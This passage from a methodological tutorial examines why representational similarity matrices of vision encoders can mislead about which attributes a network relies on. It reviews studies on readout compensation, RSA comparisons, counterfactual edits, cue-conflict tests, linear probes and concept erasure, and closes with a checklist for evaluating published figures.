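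They found that the balance of the held-out set mattered most. Retraining on a set with the same group balance as the original training data brought no improvement, but retraining on a better-balanced set greatly improved worst-group accuracy. Some methods that seem to work without group labels achieve this balance indirectly, for example by giving more weight to images that the original network classified poorly. O'Mahony and colleagues' selection of uncertain images may work for the same reason. The attributes a readout relies on therefore depend heavily on the data used to train it, and the encoder's RSM contains no information about those data.

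A shortcut can also remain in the embeddings after the network has learned the attribute that defines the label. *Complexity Matters* (2024) reports this for the networks it studied and gives evidence that separate parts of the network handled the two attributes. Retraining the last layer reduced the network's reliance on the part that handled the shortcut. A matrix sorted by the shortcut could therefore show clear structure even if the last layer gives the shortcut little weight.

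Retraining a classifier on the embeddings can't restore information that the encoder has lost. *Freeze then Train* (2022) analyses a two-layer linear network in which both the defining attribute and the shortcut are noisy. Roughly, ordinary training guarantees embeddings good enough for this retraining only if the defining attribute is less noisy than the shortcut.

### Different matrices, identical outputs

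The matrix can also change while the behaviour stays the same. The rescaling described earlier turns (2s, p) into (s, 2p), and the readout compensates, so every score is unchanged. However, the cosine between the square on the left and the square on the right falls from 0.6 to -0.6, and the cosine between the square on the left and the heart on the left rises from -0.6 to 0.6.

In general, a linear readout with weights w gives an embedding z the score wᵀz. For any invertible matrix A,

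wᵀz = (wᵀA⁻¹)(Az)

so multiplying the embeddings by A and the readout's weights by its inverse leaves every score unchanged. The cosines are guaranteed to stay the same only if A rotates or reflects the embedding space, stretches it equally in all directions, or combines these operations. Cain's experiments on trained networks, described earlier, used maps that stretched some directions more than others.

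Doubling a rectified unit's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the effect on later layers. Two networks can therefore compute the same function with different embeddings, even if nobody has inserted an extra map.

The readout doesn't need to compensate for directions it ignores. In the earlier example of embeddings dominated by brightness, a readout could give brightness a weight of zero. Brightness would then have no effect on the score, but a matrix sorted by brightness would still show strong blocks. A linear readout that computes three scores from an encoder's 84 outputs ignores at least 81 independent directions.

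Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption as an extreme example. It lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, so every step's result is also encrypted. The system can therefore use an attribute that the usual analyses would not find in its internal states. Lampinen and colleagues note that the technique is too slow for many practical uses, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so opaque.

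One way to avoid these ambiguities is to compute the RSM from the readout's scores instead of the embeddings. The scores stay the same when the readout compensates for a change in the embeddings, but they change when the last layer is retrained. It makes sense to subtract each image's mean score first, since adding the same number to all of an image's scores doesn't change its class probabilities. However, this matrix describes the whole network, and it no longer shows attributes that the encoder represents but the readout ignores.

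### Four units on a ring

The four-unit example of Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, introduced earlier, shows a different way for the matrix to change while the function stays the same, with no rescaling. For an input at angle α on the circle and a unit with preferred direction θ, the response is

h(α) = max(0, cos(α - θ))

The four units have preferred directions φ, φ + 90°, φ + 180° and φ + 270°, so changing φ turns the whole arrangement. For φ between 0° and 90°, inputs at 0° and 90° have the embeddings

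h(0°) = (cos φ, 0, 0, sin φ)

h(90°) = (sin φ, cos φ, 0, 0)

Both have length 1, because cos²φ + sin²φ = 1. Only the first unit responds to both inputs, so their cosine similarity is sin φ cos φ:

| Shift φ | Cosine between inputs 90° apart |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0 |
| 15° | 0.25 |
| 30° | 0.43 |
| 45° | 0.50 |

Beyond 45°, the similarity falls again and reaches zero at 90°, when each unit has moved to its neighbour's original direction. Inputs 180° apart never activate the same unit, so their similarity is always zero.

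For inputs at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the matrix at φ = 0° has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, as if the four directions were unrelated. At φ = 45°, it has bands next to the diagonal and in two corners, the typical pattern for a circular attribute.

A linear readout can reconstruct the input perfectly in both cases. It multiplies each unit's response by a vector of length one in that unit's preferred direction and adds the results. The first and third units have opposite preferred directions and are never active together, so together they contribute the input's component along that axis. The second and fourth units contribute its component along the perpendicular axis. Adding the two components gives the original input for any φ, as long as the readout's vectors rotate with the units' preferred directions.

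### When the matrix stays the same

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth prove that a shift leaves the full matrix of dot products unchanged if and only if a single rotation or reflection of the embedding space maps every old embedding to its new one. An encoder that gives the input at angle α the embedding (cos α, sin α) meets this condition, because shifting the angle rotates the embedding. The four rectified units don't meet it for most shifts, because different inputs activate different units and no single rotation or reflection works for all of them. A shift of 90° is an exception because it only reorders the units.

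The choice of test inputs also matters. Rotating the units one way changes the embeddings in the same way as rotating all the inputs the other way. So if the inputs cover the circle evenly and finely, the mean similarity of inputs 90° apart is 1/π (about 0.32) for every φ. The whole curve of mean similarity against distance is likewise independent of φ. Individual cells of the matrix still depend on φ, so a cell-by-cell comparison of two matrices could show a difference even when their curves are identical.

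The effect shrinks quickly as more units cover the circle. If the number of units n is a multiple of four and each unit still responds to half the circle, the greatest change in a cosine is

Δ = (2/n) tan(π/n)

This gives 0.5 for four units, 0.10 for eight and 0.02 for sixteen. With 84 units it would be less than 0.001. But the effect can still be noticeable if each unit responds to a narrower range of directions.

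Training can also reduce the effective number of units. In one simulation, the 15 units of a small autoencoder gradually lined up along four perpendicular directions. In another, a penalty on activity left only four units active. The arrangement kept drifting after the units had lined up, and the RSM changed with it.

### The effect in networks trained on images

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth then trained 1,000 small autoencoders on 180 rotated versions of one handwritten Japanese character. Each autoencoder's hidden units came to respond to different ranges of rotation, and the researchers used these responses to estimate each arrangement's shift φ. Among the networks with 15 active units, the similarity of two images 25 degrees apart was strongly correlated with the size of the shift (0.76), but the reconstruction error was not (0.03).

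Centred kernel alignment (CKA) scores how well two whole similarity matrices agree. In one study, the more the shifts of two networks differed, the lower their CKA score was (correlation -0.91). A researcher who compared just two of these networks could have taken a low score as evidence that they had learned different things.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth also rotated an image and presented it to three pretrained encoders, ResNet-18, ConvNeXt-Tiny and DINOv2. Changing the starting angle systematically changed the matrix in all three. They present this result only as proof that the matrices of such encoders can depend on the starting angle. This part of the study did not involve different networks with equivalent functions.

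The argument also requires the task to be symmetric under rotation. All rotations must be equally common, rotating the input must either rotate the correct output by the same amount or leave it unchanged, and the measure of error must not favour any direction. If upright images have a special meaning, shifting the encoder's arrangement can affect performance.

In dSprites, orientation comes closest to meeting these conditions for a shape classifier, because all orientations are equally common and none changes the correct label. The argument doesn't apply to horizontal position, because its range has two ends. In the biased training sets, position also isn't independent of the label.

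### Similar matrices from different attributes

A similarity matrix can be even more misleading when a researcher uses it to compare two encoders. In Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, the simplest example has two encoders and inputs that are points on a plane. One encoder's similarities depend on the distance between two points and the other's on the angle between them, as seen from the origin. Dujmović and colleagues tested both on two pairs of clusters:

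| Cluster centres | Distance between centres | Cosine between centres |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 8) and (8, 1) | 9.9 | 0.25 |
| (1, 1) and (8, 8) | 9.9 | 1 |

Both encoders separate the first pair of clusters, and their matrices are highly correlated. Only the encoder based on distance separates the second pair, and the correlation is low. The encoders agreed in the first test because the clusters chosen happened to differ in both distance and angle.

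Dujmović and colleagues then trained versions of VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. They trained one network on the original photographs and others on copies in which the location of a single pixel marked the category. In one condition, they placed the pixels so that categories with similar embeddings in the first network had nearby pixels.

The networks trained with the pixels classified photographs perfectly when the pixel was present and at about chance when it wasn't. The ordinary network ignored the pixels. Yet on photographs where the pixel locations matched the similarities between categories, the two kinds of network had matrices about as similar as those of two ordinary networks. The agreement was much lower when the locations were unrelated to those similarities, or when similar categories had pixels far apart.

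The evidence is fairly convincing that the networks trained with pixels differed from the ordinary network in their embeddings, not only in their readouts. Dujmović and colleagues argue that if only the readouts had differed, the agreement would not have depended on where the pixels were. On photographs without the pixels, agreement with the ordinary network was low in all three conditions, which would be surprising if the networks had kept the ordinary embeddings. However, the networks in this experiment started from ImageNet weights, so they may have kept some ordinary features.

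The next experiment used networks that started from random weights. Dujmović and colleagues took photographs that other researchers had shown to macaques and added small white patches, which the monkeys had never seen. They placed the patches according to the similarities in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex. A network that relied entirely on the patches matched the monkeys' matrix as well as a network trained on ImageNet and the unmodified photographs did.

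The main comparison used only eight categories, which give 28 pairs, though the results for all 3,200 images were qualitatively similar. A more serious objection is that real photographs are unlikely to contain a shortcut whose spacing was fitted to brain data.

In a final experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used the 92 test images from the 2008 comparison of humans and monkeys. They chose the pixel locations according to the categories alone, instead of fitting them to brain data. They put the pixels for animate categories near each other and away from those for inanimate ones, and the pixels for faces near each other. Networks trained with these pixels matched the human matrix as well as a network trained on ordinary photographs. Networks trained with randomly placed pixels matched it significantly less well.

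Many attributes of real photographs could give similar patterns of similarity between categories. For example, cats and dogs resemble each other more than they resemble aeroplanes in shape, colour and texture, so encoders that depend on different attributes could still produce similar matrices. Dujmović and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments show only that this is plausible, and don't identify the cause of any published match between networks and brains.

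A balanced test set removes the problem for attributes with labels. If shape and position are independent, a shape-only encoder and a position-only encoder have nearly uncorrelated matrices. With photographs, though, researchers often don't know which attributes to balance.

### The case for RSA

Dujmović and colleagues criticise drawing conclusions about mechanisms from a match between two complicated systems, but recommend using RSA to compare a system with matrices derived from explicit hypotheses. Sorting an RSM by shape is similar, because it tests for a pattern the researcher specified in advance. Attributes that vary together with shape can still confound the result, but at least the researcher knows which attribute to separate from the others.

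*Statistical inference on representational geometries* gives a mathematical argument for RSA. A single linear readout uses only one direction in the embedding space. The full matrix of distances captures the information available to every linear readout, provided the researcher first transforms the embeddings so that noise is equally strong in all directions.

This is a good answer to the rescaling argument when a system is noisy. Suppose each number in an embedding picks up random noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 just before it reaches the readout. With the embedding (2s, p), the readout gets the shape wrong in about one in 30,000 images and the position wrong in 2.3% of them. With (s, 2p) and the same noise, the two error rates swap. The matrices differ because the embeddings support different levels of accuracy for shape and position.

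A trained encoder usually gives an image the same embedding every time, so it has no noise to set the scale. A researcher could treat variation among images with the same shape and position as noise, but the result would depend on the choice of test images. The argument is therefore stronger for brain recordings than for most artificial encoders. It doesn't resolve the ring example, because the shifted arrangements are still equally good for tasks that respect the symmetry when every unit has equal noise.

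Lampinen and colleagues found in their experiments that the easy attributes that dominated the matrices did affect the networks' outputs, and that networks looked similar partly because they performed some of the same computations. They also suggest that the similarities researchers often find between systems may reflect constraints on what a system can learn or compute efficiently. However, these similarities might also come mainly from the easiest attributes, which almost any system would learn.

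### Which comparisons survive

The matrices are most useful for comparing encoders that differ in one known way. For example, a researcher could train five encoders on biased dSprites images and five on unbiased ones, using the same architecture, training procedure and type of readout. The researcher would then test all ten on the same balanced images. A consistent difference in the position contrast between the two groups would be good evidence that the bias changed how the embeddings are organised.

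The repeated training runs also show how much the matrices vary because of shifts like φ. The shared architecture and procedure make large differences in scale between the two groups less likely but don't rule them out.

It is safer to compare contrasts or similarity-versus-distance curves than individual matrix cells, because averages are less sensitive to how the units happen to be arranged.

Fixing the readout's weights is an even stricter condition. If a researcher continues to train an encoder but freezes its readout, changing the embedding from (2s, p) to (s, 2p) will generally change the scores, because the readout can't adjust to compensate. If the matrix changes but all the scores stay the same, the embeddings must have changed only along directions that don't affect the readout's output.

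Comparisons between unrelated networks on ordinary photographs give much weaker evidence, because the networks differ in architecture, scale and training data, and many image attributes vary together. In *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024) therefore urge researchers to focus on studies that manipulate the images to test a specific theory. For instance, if two encoders' matrices appear to agree because both encoders depend on shape, the matrices should still agree after the researcher varies colour and texture independently of shape.

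## Testing reliance directly

The most direct test of reliance is to change one attribute, keep everything else the same and record the output.

Take the embeddings (2s, p) again, with s for shape and p for position, and suppose the readout has the weights 0.1 and 1. The score is then 0.2s + p, and the network answers "square" if it is positive:

| Image | Score | After changing shape | After changing position |
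|---|---|---|---|
| square, left | 1.2 | 0.8 | -0.8 |
| square, right | -0.8 | -1.2 | 1.2 |
| heart, left | 0.8 | 1.2 | -1.2 |
| heart, right | -1.2 | -0.8 | 0.8 |

Changing the position moves every score by 2 and reverses every answer, while changing the shape moves every score by 0.4 and leaves the answers the same. But shape has four times the contrast of position in the similarity matrix (1.6 against 0.4), so someone who inferred reliance from the blocks would wrongly rank shape above position.

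### Changing one attribute in the image

dSprites makes this test easy because it contains every combination of attributes. For each test image, the researcher picks another that differs only in horizontal position, runs both through the network, and records the change in score and whether the answer changed. The average should use absolute changes. In the table above, changing the shape lowers the score of squares and raises that of hearts, so the signed changes average zero.

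The effect also depends on the size of the change. Moving a shape by one pixel can affect the score very differently from moving it across the whole image, so it's best to plot the change in score against the distance moved.

The test can give a false positive if it creates unfamiliar images. A network trained with squares only at the left has never seen one at the right, and its score might change for that reason alone. The wrong answers help to distinguish the two explanations. If the network has learned to use position, it should label squares at the right specifically as hearts, while unfamiliarity could produce any error.

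Photographs are harder because editing tools often change more than the intended attribute. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), edits to a face's "male" attribute also removed makeup, because the two attributes were correlated in the training data. If a classifier's output changed after such an edit, the missing makeup could be the reason. Edits can also fail because of a prompt's wording. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) found that one text-based editing method depended heavily on word choice: "old" could fail to age a face where "aged" worked, and the reverse happened with a different prompt.

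Researchers can measure these side effects with separate attribute classifiers. *CASL* (2026) divides the average change in the target attribute's score by the average change in all the others. However, this ratio can be high even when one side effect is large. If one of 39 other attributes changes as much as the target and the rest stay the same, the ratio is 39, which suggests that side effects are small. The largest side effect is therefore also worth reporting.

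### Suppressing an attribute

Another option is to remove most of an attribute from the image and see how much accuracy falls. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, did this with 800 photographs in 16 categories. They cut the images into a grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt shape, smoothed fine detail to reduce texture, and converted the images to greyscale to remove colour. A three-by-three grid mainly disrupted global shape, and a six-by-six grid also disrupted local shape. The table shows the fraction of the original accuracy that remained:

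| Observer | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0.965 | 0.763 | 0.979 | 0.999 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 0.832 | 0.276 | 0.795 | 0.924 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 0.943 | 0.618 | 0.867 | 0.948 |
| Vision transformer | 0.930 | 0.636 | 0.921 | 0.977 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 0.959 | 0.758 | 0.949 | 0.984 |

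Burgert and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks rely mainly on local shape. The large difference between the two ResNet-50s shows that reliance depends on training as well as architecture.

The comparison between shape and texture is weaker than it looks because the treatments were not equally strong. By the paper's measures, the smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while shuffling a six-by-six grid left about 18% of the shape. A stronger filter might have lowered accuracy further, but it would also have damaged shape. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that suppression is incomplete and that shuffling adds artificial edges. Comparisons between networks under the same treatment are safer, although some networks may have been trained on similarly distorted images.

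Removing colour generally hurt accuracy much more on the medical datasets than on ordinary photographs. Satellite and aerial images were the most sensitive to the loss of texture.

### Accuracy where the shortcut and the label disagree

If the researcher can't edit the images, existing ones may separate the shortcut from the label. The researcher can divide the test images into groups by label and shortcut value and calculate the accuracy for each group. In the worked example, accuracy is 100% for squares on the left and hearts on the right, and 0% for the other two groups.

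If a network classifies a fraction f of the images by position and the rest correctly by shape, its accuracy is 1 when position and shape agree and 1 - f when they disagree. The gap between the two accuracies is f, so it is a more sensitive measure than overall accuracy on the fair dSprites test, which fell by only 2f/3.

The gap between overall and worst-group accuracy is often large. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) reports that baseline CLIP scores 92.78% overall on CelebA but 77.78% on the worst group. On Waterbirds, the figures are 68.81% and 22.43%.

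Small groups make such figures noisy. In the same paper, removing selected features from one layer raised worst-group accuracy on CelebA to 85.56%. The published percentages are consistent with a worst group of 180 images, which would make the gain 14 more images classified correctly. This was also one of more than 40 combinations of layer and feature set, so chance could account for part of the gain.

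A group can also be difficult for reasons unrelated to the shortcut, as the Waterbirds network trained on grey backgrounds showed. A network trained without the shortcut can be tested on the same groups to show how much of the gap to expect even without the shortcut.

It's also important to report accuracy for every group, because worst-group accuracy alone doesn't show which group is worst. *Single-weight Model Editing for Post-hoc Spurious Correlation Neutralization* (2025) weakened a shortcut feature by increasing amounts. Worst-group accuracy rose and then fell, because a different group had become the worst.

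### Conflicting cues

A conflict test gives the network an image in which two attributes point to different answers. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made the best-known version. They used style transfer, which repaints one image with the patterns of another, to combine the shape of one object with the texture of a different one, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They showed 1,280 of these images to people and to four convolutional networks and calculated

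shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

People chose the shape in 95.9% of the answers that matched either cue, while ResNet-50 chose it in 22.1%. Training a ResNet-50 on images with randomly replaced textures raised that share to 81%, so the architecture can use shape.

Shape bias leaves out answers that match neither cue. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures therefore gets the same shape bias as one that recognises 80% and 20%. The problem is serious here because ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, choosing among all their labels, recognised on average only 4% of the shapes and 21% of the textures. People also often disagreed about which texture they saw.

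Style transfer also spreads the texture over the background, so texture covers more of the image than the object does. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) removed the texture from the background. This raised the shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images had, without any change to the networks.

Kim and colleagues built a replacement test with 6,000 images in 20 categories, chosen so that people and networks could recognise the cues. The test presents shape and texture separately and scores each cue by the average of 1/r, where r is the rank of the correct label among all the network's labels. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the old test and 0.49, or almost no preference, on the new one.

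I would not treat the new figure as the true one, because half of the categories were chosen for distinctive shapes and half for distinctive textures, and other categories could give a different balance. Showing the cues separately also measures how well a network can use each one, and the cue it uses better may not be the one it relies on when they conflict. Kim and colleagues validated the test partly by checking that shape-focused training increased the preference for shape, so the test was partly designed to agree with existing expectations.

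The evidence on current encoders leans towards shape, at least for those trained with text. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, the new test showed a shape bias in all the OpenCLIP and DINOv2 encoders, while the old test showed a clear bias in only one of three OpenCLIP encoders. CLIP was also the closest to humans in the suppression experiment. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) still found a texture bias in standard encoders on its own conflict images, and a marked shift towards shape when text guided the training.

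These results describe an encoder together with a readout. Kim and colleagues had to train a linear classifier on the frozen OpenCLIP and DINOv2 embeddings to test them, and a different classifier might have relied on different cues. In an extreme case, one model in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) gave erratic shape and texture answers because its classification layer still had its random initial weights.

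### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression fitted to frozen embeddings. The shape classifiers in the dSprites tutorial are examples. A probe tests whether an attribute can be decoded from the embeddings, not whether the network's own readout uses it.

Accuracy on the training images means little, because with 84 numbers per embedding, a linear classifier can generally fit any two-way labelling of 85 images. With 170 images, it can still fit about half of all possible labellings.

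As a control, the researcher can shuffle the labels before training the probe. Accuracy on held-out images should then fall to chance. If it doesn't, information has leaked between the training and test sets. For tissue patches, the researcher has to shuffle labels between whole slides, so that all patches from a slide still share a label. Otherwise, the control would miss a probe that predicts a patch's diagnosis by matching the patch to a slide in the training set.

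An untrained encoder is a useful baseline for probes too. Sonthalia, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *On the rankability of visual embeddings*, used both trained and untrained encoders to study continuous attributes. For each attribute, they looked for a single direction v in the embedding space such that sorting images by the dot product v · z put them in the right order. They measured success with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. Some of the averages over seven encoders were:

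| Attribute | Untrained encoder | Pretrained encoder, one direction | Pretrained encoder, nonlinear probe | Fine-tuned encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age (Adience) | 0.266 | 0.861 | 0.878 | 0.910 |
| Head tilt up or down | 0.405 | 0.803 | 0.811 | 0.975 |
| Head turn left or right | 0.078 | 0.434 | 0.597 | 0.967 |
| Head tilt to one side | 0.151 | 0.218 | 0.326 | 0.859 |

A correlation of 0.4 would be unimpressive for tilting the head up or down, because untrained encoders already reach it. For age, one direction captures almost everything the nonlinear probe could find. The embeddings contain much less linear information about sideways tilt, even though the fine-tuned encoders could learn it.

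Two images can be enough to find a direction in embedding space that tracks an attribute. Sonthalia and colleagues subtracted the embedding of an image low in the attribute from that of an image high in it, then sorted the other images along this direction. For age on the Adience dataset, the sorted order had an average correlation of about 0.75 with age.

A direction that orders images by one attribute may also order them by another. A direction trained to rank photographs by crowd size ranked the faces in Adience by age with a correlation of -0.39. The probe may therefore have learned a feature merely correlated with its target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) found that probes gave weight to other features even in a setup designed to favour learning only the intended one.

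Sonthalia and colleagues didn't test whether moving an embedding along these directions changes a network's output. Their rank correlations also don't indicate how visible an attribute would be in a similarity matrix.

### Probes and interventions on the same network

Recent studies have compared the two kinds of evidence directly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black squares and rectangles. The network has patch vectors and another vector, called the CLS token, that collects information for the final answer. Huang and Chang used activation patching, which copies a vector from one image's run into the same place in another's and lets the network continue.

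In one experiment, both images contained object A, but only one also contained object B. Copying A's middle-layer vector from the two-object image into the one-object image changed the model's answer from 1 to 2, although A looked the same in both. Probes recovered the count poorly from object vectors in those layers. In the final layers, their accuracy exceeded 90%, but copying the vectors no longer affected the answer. Probes could recover the count from the CLS token by the middle layers, but copying that token changed the answer only in the final layers.

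The failure in the final layers is partly due to the architecture. In a standard vision transformer, the classifier uses only the CLS token, so nothing in the object vectors can affect the output after the last attention step. The middle-layer result is more surprising. It shows that a weak probe result can coexist with a strong effect, but one network and 20 image pairs are too few to show how often this happens.

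In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles text and images. The intervention had its largest effect at layer 5, but the probe's accuracy did not distinguish that layer from the others.

Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, probed a language model for truthfulness and then removed features from it. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model changed up to 27% of the outputs, compared with 6% for equally large sets of features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features. Some of the features that mattered to the probe also mattered to the model, but the probe's weights alone weren't enough to identify them.

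A probe's training method affects how well it predicts the effects of interventions. Suppose an encoder gives each image the embedding (2s + noise, p, 0.01s), and the readout uses only the first two numbers. An unregularised regression for shape, s, would put a weight of 100 on the third number, which predicts shape exactly. But changing that number, which the readout ignores, would leave the output unchanged. Ridge regression penalises large weights, so with a suitable penalty it would mostly use the first number instead.

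*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) found this pattern in trained networks. Unregularised probes decoded their targets well but failed when the researchers intervened along their directions. Ridge probes mostly succeeded if the researchers chose the penalty by its effect under intervention, and their directions had high variance. This is modest support for methods that take variance into account, such as similarity matrices, but choosing the penalty already required an intervention.

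### Removing or swapping part of an embedding

Intervening on the embedding tests the readout without the need for edited images. In the worked example, setting the position component to zero leaves a score of 0.2s, so the network classifies every image by shape and gets all of them right. Setting the shape component to zero leaves a score of p and changes none of the network's answers, although it removes four fifths of the embeddings' variance.

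Swapping replaces the component with that of another image. If v is the attribute's direction, with length one, the new embedding is

z′ = z - (v · z)v + (v · z₂)v

where z₂ is the embedding of the other image. The swapped component has a value that occurs naturally, whereas a component of zero may give the readout an embedding unlike any it has seen.

With real encoders, the researcher must first find the attribute's direction. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) describes two common methods of linear concept erasure. Iterative nullspace projection trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats until no linear classifier succeeds. Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) calculates the smallest change to the embeddings that prevents any linear classifier from predicting the attribute.

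A nonlinear classifier may still recover the attribute after linear erasure, as *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) notes. This matters less if the network's readout is linear and acts directly on the erased embeddings. If nonlinear layers follow, they might use the remaining information, so an unchanged output doesn't rule out reliance on the attribute.

Removing any direction can affect the output, so a control is needed. *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail* (2026) took the internal vectors from which a probe could best decode an attribute and replaced them with an average vector. It compared the resulting drop in accuracy with the drop from replacing vectors at random positions. For a single embedding, the equivalent control is to remove random directions that carry as much variance as the attribute's direction.

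### What erasure does to correlated attributes

Erasing one attribute can damage another if the two are correlated in the images used to fit the erasure. Suppose that 80% of the squares are on the left and 80% of the hearts on the right. The correlation between s and p is then 0.6, and applying LEACE to position turns (2s, p) into

(2s - 1.2p, 0)

The second number disappears, as intended, but the first has changed as well:

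| Image | First number before | First number after |
|---|---|---|
| square, left | 2 | 0.8 |
| square, right | 2 | 3.2 |
| heart, left | -2 | -3.2 |
| heart, right | -2 | -0.8 |

A readout with weights (1, 0) ignores position, but its score for the square on the left falls from 2 to 0.8. A researcher who saw only this change could wrongly conclude that the readout relied on position. Fitting LEACE on balanced images avoids this error because LEACE then produces (2s, 0).

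The erasure is also less complete than a probe would suggest. The first number now averages zero on both sides, so a linear probe trained with a standard loss can't improve on a constant guess. Among squares, however, 0.8 means left and 3.2 means right, so anyone who knows the shape can still read off the position.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) found the same kind of leakage in four image encoders, using 85 pairs of attributes from CelebA. After LEACE, a linear probe on the fitting data scored exactly 0.5, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. But 91.5% to 97.3% of the information available to someone who knew a correlated attribute remained. For CLIP, a linear classifier given the correlated attribute scored 0.579, so the leak was consistent but not large. Erasure also reduced the accuracy of classifiers for other attributes, and the reduction was larger when the correlation was stronger.

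Attributes can interfere even on balanced images if the encoder represents them along overlapping directions. *Hidden not Deleted* (2026) considers two unit vectors with a cosine of ρ. Removing one by orthogonal projection shortens the other to √(1 - ρ²), which is 0.6 at ρ = 0.8. An oblique projection can remove the first and preserve the second in full, but it stretches some vectors by at least 1/√(1 - ρ²). This factor is 1.67 at ρ = 0.8 and about 7 at ρ = 0.99, so the projection can greatly amplify noise.

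After erasing an attribute from the embedding, the researcher should check how well probes can still decode the other attributes, and how much the output changes among images that match on those attributes. If changing the image and changing the embedding give different results, the image test is closer to the definition of reliance, provided the edit changes only the intended attribute.

### Reading the matrix and the intervention together

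The embeddings (2s, p) can produce all four combinations of matrix pattern and intervention result, depending on the attribute and the readout's weights:

| Pattern in the matrix | Output changes with the attribute | Reading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | Yes | The attribute organises the embeddings, and the network relies on it | Shape, weights (1, 0) |
| Visible | No | The encoder represents the attribute, but this readout ignores it; another readout might not | Shape, weights (0, 1) |
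| Absent | Yes | The network relies on an attribute that explains little of the variance | Position, weights (0.1, 1) |
| Absent | No | There is no evidence of reliance, though a probe might still decode the attribute | Position, weights (1, 0) |

A "no" in the second column means the output stayed the same for the changes and images tested. A "yes" supports reliance on the attribute only as strongly as the evidence that the edit changed nothing else. If the matrix doesn't show the pattern but the output changes, it makes sense to check the edit for side effects and then sort the matrix within each value of the dominant attribute.

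The intervention is still worth running on a new network, even if it agreed with the pattern in an earlier one. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) analysed deep linear networks and found that RSA reliably tracked function only when constraints on the network determined a unique similarity matrix. Without such constraints, the correlations between matrices fluctuated unpredictably while the networks' functions stayed the same.

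### A checklist for someone else's figure

A reader can check whether the researchers report the items below. Those on the readout, interventions and groups matter most if the researchers claim that the network uses an attribute.

- **Test images:** where they come from, whether the encoder trained on them, and how strongly the attributes are correlated
- **Embeddings:** the layer, any pooling or centring, and the similarity measure
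- **Plot:** the order of the rows, the treatment of ties, and the colour limits
- **Size of the pattern:** a contrast or regression coefficient with a margin of error for every attribute tested, including those without a visible pattern
- **Baselines:** the same measurements for raw pixels and an untrained encoder
- **Training runs:** how many there were, and how the researchers chose the one in the figure
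- **Readout:** its form and the data used to train it
- **Interventions:** the change in score, the share of answers that changed, and any side effects on other attributes
- **Groups:** the accuracy and number of images for each combination of label and suspected shortcut
- **Probes:** accuracy on held-out images, with shuffled labels and an untrained encoder for comparison
- **Erasure:** the images used to fit it, the effect of removing random directions, and the damage to correlated attributes
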